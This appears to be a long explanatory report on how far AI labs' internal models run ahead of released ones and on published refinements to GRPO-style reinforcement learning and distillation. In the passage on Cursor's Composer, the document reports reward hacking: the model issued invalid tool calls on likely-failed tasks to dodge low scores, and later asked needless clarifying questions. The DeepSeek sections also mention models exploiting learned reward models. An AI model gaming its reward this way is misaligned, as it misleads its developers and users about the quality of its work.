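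GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the earliest released model that clearly matches the gold-medal result without help such as Huang and Yang's procedure. Anthropic's comparison table for Claude Mythos Preview lists GPT-5.4 at about 95% on the 2026 US olympiad, also a proof contest, while the 35 out of 42 points that earned gold is 83%. The two contests differ in difficulty, and an earlier release may have matched the result without a published test. When OpenAI cited the gold-medal score again in February 2026, it still credited only "a general-purpose reasoning model". The private lag was probably under eight months, and its lower limit depends on whether GPT-5 with Huang and Yang's procedure counts as a match.

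### Google released a weaker version first

Google announced the same score two days after OpenAI. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved the same five problems, and the contest's own coordinators graded its solutions. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) includes Google's description of the work, which shows a more specialised effort than OpenAI's. Google had given the model extra RL on proofs and multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions, and general hints on approaching Olympiad questions.

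On 1 August, eleven days after the announcement, Google put a version of Deep Think into its app for subscribers to its most expensive plan. This version was faster than the gold-medal version, but by Google's own evaluation it reached bronze level on the 2025 problems. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Subscribers did not get a Deep Think that Google described as gold-level on the same contest until 12 February 2026, almost seven months after the announcement.

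In between, on 27 November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 with open weights, and it also solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and rewarded another for proofs that the grader accepted, so training didn't depend on a checkable final answer. The imitation lag was 131 days, compared with 130 between o1-preview and R1. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore download and run a model at this level some months before Google's subscribers or, going by the clear match in March, OpenAI's customers got one. The hardware was a real obstacle, however, because DeepSeek reached its best scores by generating many proofs for each problem and checking each proof many times.

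### The model behind the 722 manuscripts

By 2026 OpenAI was regularly announcing mathematical results from models nobody else could use. In May it reported that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a long-standing conjecture about distances between points in the plane. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results came from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so in this case outsiders waited only about a month for the model.

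Five days after that release, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company described the model that produced the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so OpenAI's newest product was already well behind its best internal model in the week it went on sale.

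The timeline in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) also shows how one private result can lead to another. On 15 August, after almost a year of work, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had a breakthrough on related problems. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems and set its internal model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents had their proof 88 hours after the first one started. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool. He says OpenAI denied that the model looked up user data but did not answer his question about training.

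Later in September, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which it attributed to the Navier–Stokes model. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9% if each family answers one of them. Most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

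OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, though the team's leader believes the Lean version is sound.

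Mathematicians can check each of these proofs, but not how the model found them. OpenAI says it produced nearly every paper by giving one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model and reproduce the results. His caution also applies to the private lag, because the proofs are good evidence that OpenAI had a very capable system in September, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeds or how well it would do on ordinary work.

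The model was still unreleased in late November. OpenAI has said that it is working towards a responsible release but has not given a date. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) treats these as separate from the unreleased systems. PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December Altman described OpenAI's "next class of models" as still to come. He did not say whether that class includes the mathematics model. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* attributes the proof only to "one of its unreleased models", so it may have come from a different system.

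### How far ahead are the insiders?

GPT-4 is the usual example of a model that existed inside a company long before its release. OpenAI finished its pre-training (the initial training on text) about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. The table lists this delay alongside the other OpenAI cases.

| Result | Known inside by | Public release | Private lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pre-training | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
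| Early success of Q* | November 2023 | September 2024, as o1-preview | about 10 months or more |
| 74% on the AIME | September 2024 | December 2024, as o1 | at least 12 weeks |
| 35 points at the IMO | July 2025 | March 2026 at the latest, on the evidence of GPT-5.4 | under 8 months |
| Astra's ten research results | August 2026 | September 2026 | about 1 month or more |
| Navier–Stokes proof | September 2026 | none by 1 December 2026 | almost 3 months so far |

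These rows show no clear trend, partly because they measure different things. GPT-4 after pre-training could not yet do everything the released version did, and Q* was an early result. The other four rows start from an ability that OpenAI had already demonstrated. The table also includes only results that leaked or that OpenAI announced, so it leaves out any case where the company said nothing until the product was ready.

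Other companies' figures are also hard to interpret. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, about seven and three months before he wrote. The delay between training and release was therefore about two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine if he meant the second.

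Shlegeris estimates that he would value access to a leading AI company's private information as much as knowing now everything he will know in about 2.5 months, counting only what would help him make AI go well. The median answer from employees he asked was similar. He calls his estimate a guess and would like someone to run a proper survey.

Shlegeris's estimate covers more than unreleased models. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety methods and how companies react to signs of trouble, followed by model capabilities and then algorithms. He also hears a lot from friends at the companies, so someone without those contacts would presumably gain more from working there. If a company published a model's test results early, it could hold back the model for six months without changing his estimate much. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview.

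Shlegeris expects competition to keep release delays short. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it had a large lead, and he doubts it could do so now. His argument assumes that no company pulls far ahead. If one did, for instance because its models were speeding up its own research, it would have more reason to keep its best model for internal use instead of selling it. He thinks insiders' advantage could then grow a great deal.

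In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI was testing prototypes and components but had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced a model with a gold-medal Olympiad result and said it would not release anything like it for months. Both statements can be true if the Olympiad model was excellent at proofs but unremarkable or impractical at most other things. It would then not count as a "complete" system, though research models like it give the first sign of a new ability. Altman's statement is also weak evidence about late 2026, when OpenAI described an internal model as well ahead of its flagship.

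More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. An Anthropic mathematician had already used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people at the companies wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would make the gap between internal and released models permanent.

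These sources are anonymous, and people who are worried about a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter than others. The widening gap that Mills reports is between what the best models can do and how well people can control them, and a model can become harder to control without taking longer to release. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases. The evidence that the private lag is growing is therefore mostly the size of the recent jump in mathematics and the possibility that safety concerns will delay the models behind it.

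However, the lead can grow as progress speeds up, even if the delay stays the same. Suppose the length of task that a company's best model can complete doubles every D months, and the company releases each model L months after finishing it. The internal model can then handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the public one can. With a three-month delay, that is about 1.4 times as long if the doubling time is six months, twice as long if it is three months, and four times as long if it is six weeks. This may explain how the short lag Shlegeris describes and the large gap employees describe can both be accurate.

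Composer, a coding model made by the code editor company Cursor, is at the opposite extreme from GPT-4. Cursor described its procedure in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). It serves a version of the model to users and turns their reactions into rewards, based on signals such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user replies with a complaint. It then updates the model, runs tests to catch anything that got worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day. The speed also helps training, because the rollouts come from almost the same model that Cursor is updating.

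The five-hour delay for Composer and the seven-month delay for GPT-4 are hard to compare because they involve different kinds of release. Each Composer update makes a small change to a model that users already have and that Cursor trained in the ordinary way before launch. GPT-4 was a new generation, and OpenAI had to find out what it could do. Still, Cursor's procedure shows how short the lag can be for the RL step alone when a company has a working product and automated tests.

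Training on live use also exposes users to mistakes in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any rollout containing an invalid tool call (a malformed request to run a command or edit a file). Its model, Composer, learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so spared it a low score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and Cursor changed the reward again. People were already using the affected versions when staff noticed these problems.

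## GRPO and its published refinements

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the algorithm behind it, GRPO, had been public for eleven months. OpenAI had not named the algorithm it used for o1, so R1 gave outside researchers their first detailed account of how to train a model of that kind. Several groups tried to reproduce R1, ran into problems and published fixes. Some of those fixes appeared in released models within weeks.

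### What GRPO removes from PPO

PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs up to four models at once. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* lists them as the model being trained, a frozen copy for measuring drift, a reward model and a value model. The value model predicts the final score of an unfinished answer. PPO uses that prediction as its baseline, so if the value model predicts 0.25 partway through an answer that ends up scoring 1, PPO makes the tokens written from that point on more likely.

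DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to remove the value model. A value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the score normally arrives only after the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that long reasoning makes the final score even harder to predict from an unfinished answer, because the model may write down a wrong idea and correct it a page later.

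GRPO instead generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares their scores:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, and every token in that rollout gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. Unlike the simple baseline in the primes example, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a step researchers later disagreed about.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of an update. For each token it calculates a ratio, ρ, which is the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability when the rollout was written. Training then maximises the average of

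min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ]

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token from a good rollout stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely. GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts. It also subtracts the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy at this stage, whereas PPO subtracts it from the score at every token. DeepSeek suspects that PPO's version discourages long answers, because the penalties add up as the answer grows.

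Dropping the value model does not seem to make the trained model much better. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO by training a 16-billion-parameter model and testing it on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse with a common default for λ, a setting that controls how much it relies on the value model's later predictions, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0. Raschka also describes a study in which plain PPO with a right-or-wrong score was enough to produce longer and better reasoning. ByteDance has since published VAPO, which keeps a value model and scored about 60 on the 2024 AIME, ten points more than the company's best GRPO variant from the same starting model. GRPO's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less compute and less tuning.

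### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

As in the primes example, the group gives no signal if every attempt fails, which happens often on hard problems. A model with a 1% chance of success fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used in *DeepSeekMath*, this falls to 53%, but each problem then takes eight times as much compute. The model also learns nothing from a problem it gets right every time, and such problems become more common as training succeeds.

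### From DeepSeekMath to R1

*DeepSeekMath* describes the first GRPO run, a modest one that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. A learned reward model scored the answers. The share of MATH problems solved rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek then used GRPO in DeepSeek-V2, a general-purpose model, in May 2024.

R1-Zero used the same algorithm with a much stronger model, simpler rewards and far longer answers. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. It skipped SFT because it suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model might find. DeepSeek used a template to tell the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. Separate rule-based rewards checked the answer and the format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for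 reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the cap, and both scores and answer length jumped. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. The January 2025 version gave the final score as 71.0%.

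R1-Zero wrote longer answers as training went on, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly used "wait" much more often, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it wrote "wait", "aha" and similar phrases before any RL. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such phrases were not necessarily more accurate.

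R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on thousands of readable examples, followed by RL, another round of SFT and more RL. The first RL stage included a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance. The second added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, but its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model answers ordinary requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

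The eleven months between GRPO's publication and R1 probably did not have much to do with the algorithm. DeepSeek tried the same kind of RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of at least 32 billion parameters.

Alibaba had also adopted GRPO by August 2024, for its Qwen2-Math models, but its use of the method did not produce a model like R1. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter question-answering version of Qwen2-Math solved 7.9% of the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek later ran about 10,000 RL steps on a Qwen2-Math model of the same size and reached 22.3%. Qwen2-Math came out before o1, so it could not have picked up its reasoning from o1's published answers. The result also shows that a small model can succeed where DeepSeek's other small models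 failed, perhaps because Alibaba used so much mathematics in the initial training.

### DAPO: uninformative groups and tight clipping

*DAPO* (2025), published by ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March, began as an attempt to match R1's results. The team applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, and scored 30 on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. The team then made five changes, one after another:

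| Change, added to those above it | What it does | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Lowers the score gradually near the limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

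Dynamic sampling, which added the most, addresses groups with no signal. The system keeps generating rollouts until the batch contains only problems with both right and wrong answers. This takes extra generation, but the model reached the same score faster. The gain from each change may depend on the order in which the changes were added, so the table is weak evidence that dynamic sampling would add eight points in other set-ups.

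The ByteDance team introduced clip-higher because the model's answers to the same question were becoming nearly identical. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its contribution, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit therefore mostly restrains unlikely tokens, including those that might start a new line of reasoning. The team raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower one unchanged. If the limit held strictly, a useful token would need 22 rounds of rollouts to rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

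DeepSeek seems to have found a similar problem earlier. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives an ε of 10 for R1's first RL stage, so a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping applied. DeepSeek warns that a low ε cuts off the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. The ByteDance team had suspected that DeepSeek's report left out details needed to reproduce R1, and the value of ε may have been one of them.

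### Dr. GRPO: length and difficulty

Four days after *DAPO*, Liu, Chen and colleagues described two biases in GRPO's formula. One comes from averaging over the tokens of each rollout. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long and 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so the model can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the averaging favours short ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports the same bias from a separate analysis and finds that training on wrong answers contributes a good deal to it.

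Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which DeepSeek presented as a sign of better reasoning, may have come from the formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the same averaging in several popular PPO implementations, some older than GRPO, so the bias did not start with DeepSeek.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions. The table shows how removing the second division affects a group of eight rollouts, where "total" is the sum of the absolute advantages.

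| Correct rollouts | GRPO: right / wrong | Total | Dr. GRPO: right / wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 5.3 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 6.9 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 4 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, describes the bias as larger advantages for very easy and very hard problems than for evenly balanced ones. This is true of the one correct rollout in the first row, but the problem as a whole gets only about 66% as much weight as a balanced one under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

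The extra weight on hard problems may not be a fault. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, each with its own single adjustable parameter. GRPO made relatively faster progress than Dr. GRPO on problems near either extreme, and it raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 99%. In a real model the problems share parameters, so progress on one can help or harm another. A single success on a very hard problem may also be a lucky guess, which GRPO would reinforce strongly. A developer that mainly wants to solve harder problems might still prefer to keep the division.

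The case against the length bias is stronger. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped growing longer and the model reasoned about as well as before. Liu, Chen and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and the model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME.

### GSPO, CISPO and IcePop: unstable ratios

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The Qwen team at Alibaba found that this makes GRPO's ratios erratic. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that after each update to one 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts it used for the same rollout had changed. A token's probability can then jump because the token went through different experts, even if the update barely changed the model's overall behaviour.

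The team had first dealt with this by recording which experts each token used and forcing the same choices during the update. This "Routing Replay" let GRPO training converge but took extra memory and communication. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) instead uses one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

s = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

If one token in a 100-token answer triples in probability and the others stay the same, s is only about 1.01. GSPO clips whole rollouts according to s and no longer needs Routing Replay. However, *HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as one unit and cannot distinguish between the steps.

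In GRPO, a token from a good rollout drops out of the update entirely if its ratio passes the limit. The Chinese company MiniMax found that this often removed rare words such as "however" and "wait", which tend to mark a change of direction in the reasoning. Its method, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update. If the limit is 2 and a token's ratio is 3, the token counts with a weight of 2 instead of zero.

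IcePop, from Ant Group, addresses a mismatch that exists before any update. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. The two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities, and in mixture-of-experts models they may even choose different experts. GRPO then treats the rollouts as if the training program had generated them. IcePop divides the training program's probability for each token by the generating program's and discards tokens whose ratio is far from 1. For example, it keeps a token with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 but discards one with 0.03 and 0.30, because the ratio of 0.1 is below the lower limit of 0.5.

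### How quickly developers used them

The table separates a developer's use of its own method from adoption by others. Because reports can omit methods, the lags are upper limits.

| Method | First published | Inventors' own model | Lag (months) | Another group's model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeekMath-RL, February 2024 | 0 | Qwen2-Math, August 2024 | 6 |
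| DAPO | March 2025 | Seed-Thinking 1.5, April 2025 | 1 | MiMo-7B, April 2025 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | Oat-Zero-7B, March 2025 | 0 | Olmo 3, November 2025 | 8 |
| CISPO | June 2025 | MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | 0 | – | – |
| GSPO | July 2025 | Qwen3 updates, July 2025 | 0 | – | – |
| IcePop | September 2025 | Ring-1T, October 2025 | 1 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 |

The lags of zero and one in the fourth column are weak evidence of how research spreads, because each inventor controlled both the method's publication date and the model's release date, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. MiniMax described CISPO in the report for the model that used it. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links GSPO to the then-current Qwen3 models.

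The last column is better evidence, though it has only four entries. Xiaomi's report on MiMo-7B, published about six weeks after *DAPO*, credits outside research for dynamic sampling and clip-higher. These are small changes to an existing program, and ByteDance had released its code, so a team in the middle of a project could add them. Mistral's Magistral, released in June, used similar changes, including the higher clipping limit and the removal of uninformative groups. The Allen Institute for AI combined ideas from both March papers in Olmo 3, dropping the standard deviation as Dr. GRPO does and taking several other changes from DAPO. The institute's release schedule probably explains much of the eight-month lag, as with Meta and DPO.

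These dates are slightly uncertain. Alibaba released Qwen3, another model trained with GRPO, on 29 April 2025, but Lambert's table in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the date of its report, 14 May. A two-week difference hardly matters for RLHF's 65-month lag, but it is a third of the lag for MiMo-7B.

A lab may also use a method long before anyone publishes it. In October 2025, researchers at Xiaomi and Peking University published a way of recording which experts a model uses during generation and reusing those choices in training, and Xiaomi applied it to MiMo-V2-Flash in December. That same month, DeepSeek disclosed that it had been doing much the same since its V3 update of March 2025. DeepSeek had therefore been using its own version seven months before Xiaomi's paper, although publication dates alone would suggest that it took two months to adopt Xiaomi's idea.

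### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* also describes two approaches that failed. One was process reward models, which score each step of a solution and which OpenAI had used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. DeepSeek had tried them with GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, and they worked somewhat better than scoring only the final answer. For R1, it gave three reasons against them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a given step is right, since models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for choosing between finished answers.

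The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped programs like AlphaGo master the board game Go. It explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to decide which to pursue. A language model has far more choices at each token than a Go player has at each turn, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could grow. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. A good value model for unfinished answers also proved hard to train.

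The value model in PPO, the process reward model and the tree search are all meant to judge reasoning before it is finished. GRPO with a rule-based reward scores a response only once it has a final answer. This avoids having to judge unfinished reasoning, but it also reinforces the bad steps in a rollout that happens to end well, and it needs a result that a program can check. DeepSeek therefore went back to a learned grader for the proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2, although that model graded finished proofs rather than separate steps. The company warned that its failures with process reward models and tree search did not prove that those approaches could never work.

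### Better models or steadier training?

*DAPO* reports a 20-point gain from refining GRPO, but 17 of those points only brought ByteDance level with what DeepSeek had already achieved from the same base model with its own version of GRPO. Compared with that well-tuned run, the refined method improved the final score by three points and took half as many training steps.

Later comparisons also show small differences. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 45.2 on a medical test after training with DAPO, 44.3 with GSPO and 42.4 with CISPO. In *CorrGRPO* (2026), DAPO and CISPO averaged 50.7 and 50.3 on four programming tests. Both papers propose a different method and include these algorithms for comparison, so the researchers had little reason to favour one of them, or perhaps to tune each one carefully.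 MiniMax, by contrast, reported that CISPO matched DAPO in half the training steps. Both findings could be right, because two methods can reach similar scores at different speeds.

Even when a refinement works, its inventors may be wrong about why. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model, with and without its distinctive weighting by whole-rollout ratios. The learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO seems to work mainly because clipping whole rollouts keeps updates small.

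None of these experiments shows what a refinement contributed to a released model. To show that, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without the refinement, which is expensive, and publish both results. Many of the tests also start from Qwen2.5 models, which may be unusually easy to improve. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that these models answered questions best without a template, and suspect that Alibaba included question-and-answer text in the models' initial training. A refinement that works well on Qwen2.5 may do less for another company's model.

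The evidence that these refinements make training more stable and efficient is stronger than the evidence that they raise final scores. GSPO removed a workaround that added overhead, and Dr. GRPO saved tokens without improving the model's reasoning. Stability can still determine whether training produces a good model, since R1-Zero needed more than 10,000 steps and some runs could collapse after 2,000. A developer whose training is already stable has much less to gain from the next refinement.

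## DeepSeek-R1 and training on another model's reasoning

On 26 December 2024, 25 days before it released R1, DeepSeek released V3, a chat model that answers without reasoning at length first. DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on data derived from an internal version of R1, so some of what R1 had learned by RL reached the public through a different model. DeepSeek had offered a preview of its reasoning model since November, but V3 was the first of these releases with downloadable weights.

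### How V3 learned from R1

DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples for V3's supervised fine-tuning, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, it started from answers generated by its internal R1 model. These were accurate but too long and badly formatted, and often contained more reasoning than the problem needed.

To keep the accuracy without these faults, DeepSeek first trained an expert model for each domain, using SFT and then RL. The SFT data included each problem twice, once with a conventional answer and once with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect and verify. After hundreds of RL steps, the expert showed R1's habits even without the instruction. DeepSeek then generated many answers with the experts and selected the good, concise ones as training examples for V3.

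V3 scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, while the best of the other chat models in DeepSeek's comparison scored 23.3%. DeepSeek credits distillation from R1 for much of this lead. However, DeepSeek also trained V3 itself with GRPO, using rule-based rewards for problems that a program could check, so V3 learned some of its mathematics by RL too. DeepSeek measured the effect of R1's data only on the previous model, V2.5. The data raised V2.5's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. Its score on a programming test rose from 31.1% to 37.4% with only slightly longer answers.

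V3 also contributed to R1. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model and used V3 to clean up R1's first reasoning examples, judge some of its answers, and supply examples for writing and other general tasks. The two models' release dates therefore don't show which one an ability came from.

### Sampling, checking and fine-tuning

DeepSeek used a simpler version of the same procedure, called rejection sampling, to make most of the examples for R1's second round of SFT. It collected reasoning problems and had a partly trained R1 write several solutions to each. A program checked the final answers where it could, and V3 compared some of the others with a reference answer. DeepSeek threw out wrong solutions, along with reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. About 600,000 solutions remained, and DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 examples of other tasks, bringing the full set to about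 4.3 billion tokens.

Any other model can then train on these examples by minimising the usual SFT loss:

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here π is the student, and the sum runs over the tokens of each solution. In the primes example, rejection sampling would keep the rollout that ended in 77 and discard the other three. For the reasoning problems, training on the kept rollouts gives the same update as the policy gradient with a score of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and no baseline, except that the teacher wrote the rollouts.

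That exception matters most on hard problems. If a student fails every attempt at a problem, it learns nothing from RL on that problem. A teacher that succeeds on half its attempts has a 99.6% chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight, and the student can learn from every token of that solution. But rejection sampling, like rule-based rewards, accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

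### Distillation against RL on the same base model

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on its 800,000 examples, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and released them with R1. None of them went through RL at DeepSeek. To find out whether RL would have worked as well, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B directly by RL for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, code and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the results:

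| Test | Qwen2.5-32B after RL | Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by large-scale RL need enormous computing power and may still do worse than distilled ones. Distillation is therefore a good choice for a developer that already has a strong teacher model. But the computing power needed for distillation doesn't include what was used to train the teacher, R1.

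The comparison is also weak evidence of how far RL can take a small model. The 47% comes from one run with one set of choices, and ByteDance later reached 50% from the same base model in half the steps. Mistral's Magistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, reached 65.8% by RL alone, although it started from a different model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Xiaomi followed the R1 recipe, including its RL stages, for a model with only 7 billion parameters.

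DeepSeek expected that applying RL to the distilled models would improve them substantially, but it left that experiment to others.

Smaller students gained less. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 69.7% on the AIME, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the 1.5-billion one 28.9%. Even the smallest beat GPT-4o's 9.3% on the AIME, but it scored well below GPT-4o on the science test (33.8% against 49.9%) and the programming test (16.9% against 32.9%). No student matched R1's 79.8% on the AIME. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

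### Are a thousand examples enough?

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *s1*. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B on written-out solutions to 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The fine-tuned model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME. Adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop reasoning made it continue, which raised the score to 57%. Less than five months earlier, o1-preview had scored 44.6%.

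One explanation is that the examples taught the model very little mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that reasoning ability is already latent in the pretrained model. On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to keep working, check its steps and try again. This is plausible because 1,000 solutions cover only a tiny part of competition mathematics.

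However, a closely related model trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, more than 20 points above s1 without the added "Wait". Perhaps a model needs many examples before it uses its existing knowledge reliably, or the larger set taught it something new. We can't tell which from these two experiments, because they also used different problems and different versions of the model.

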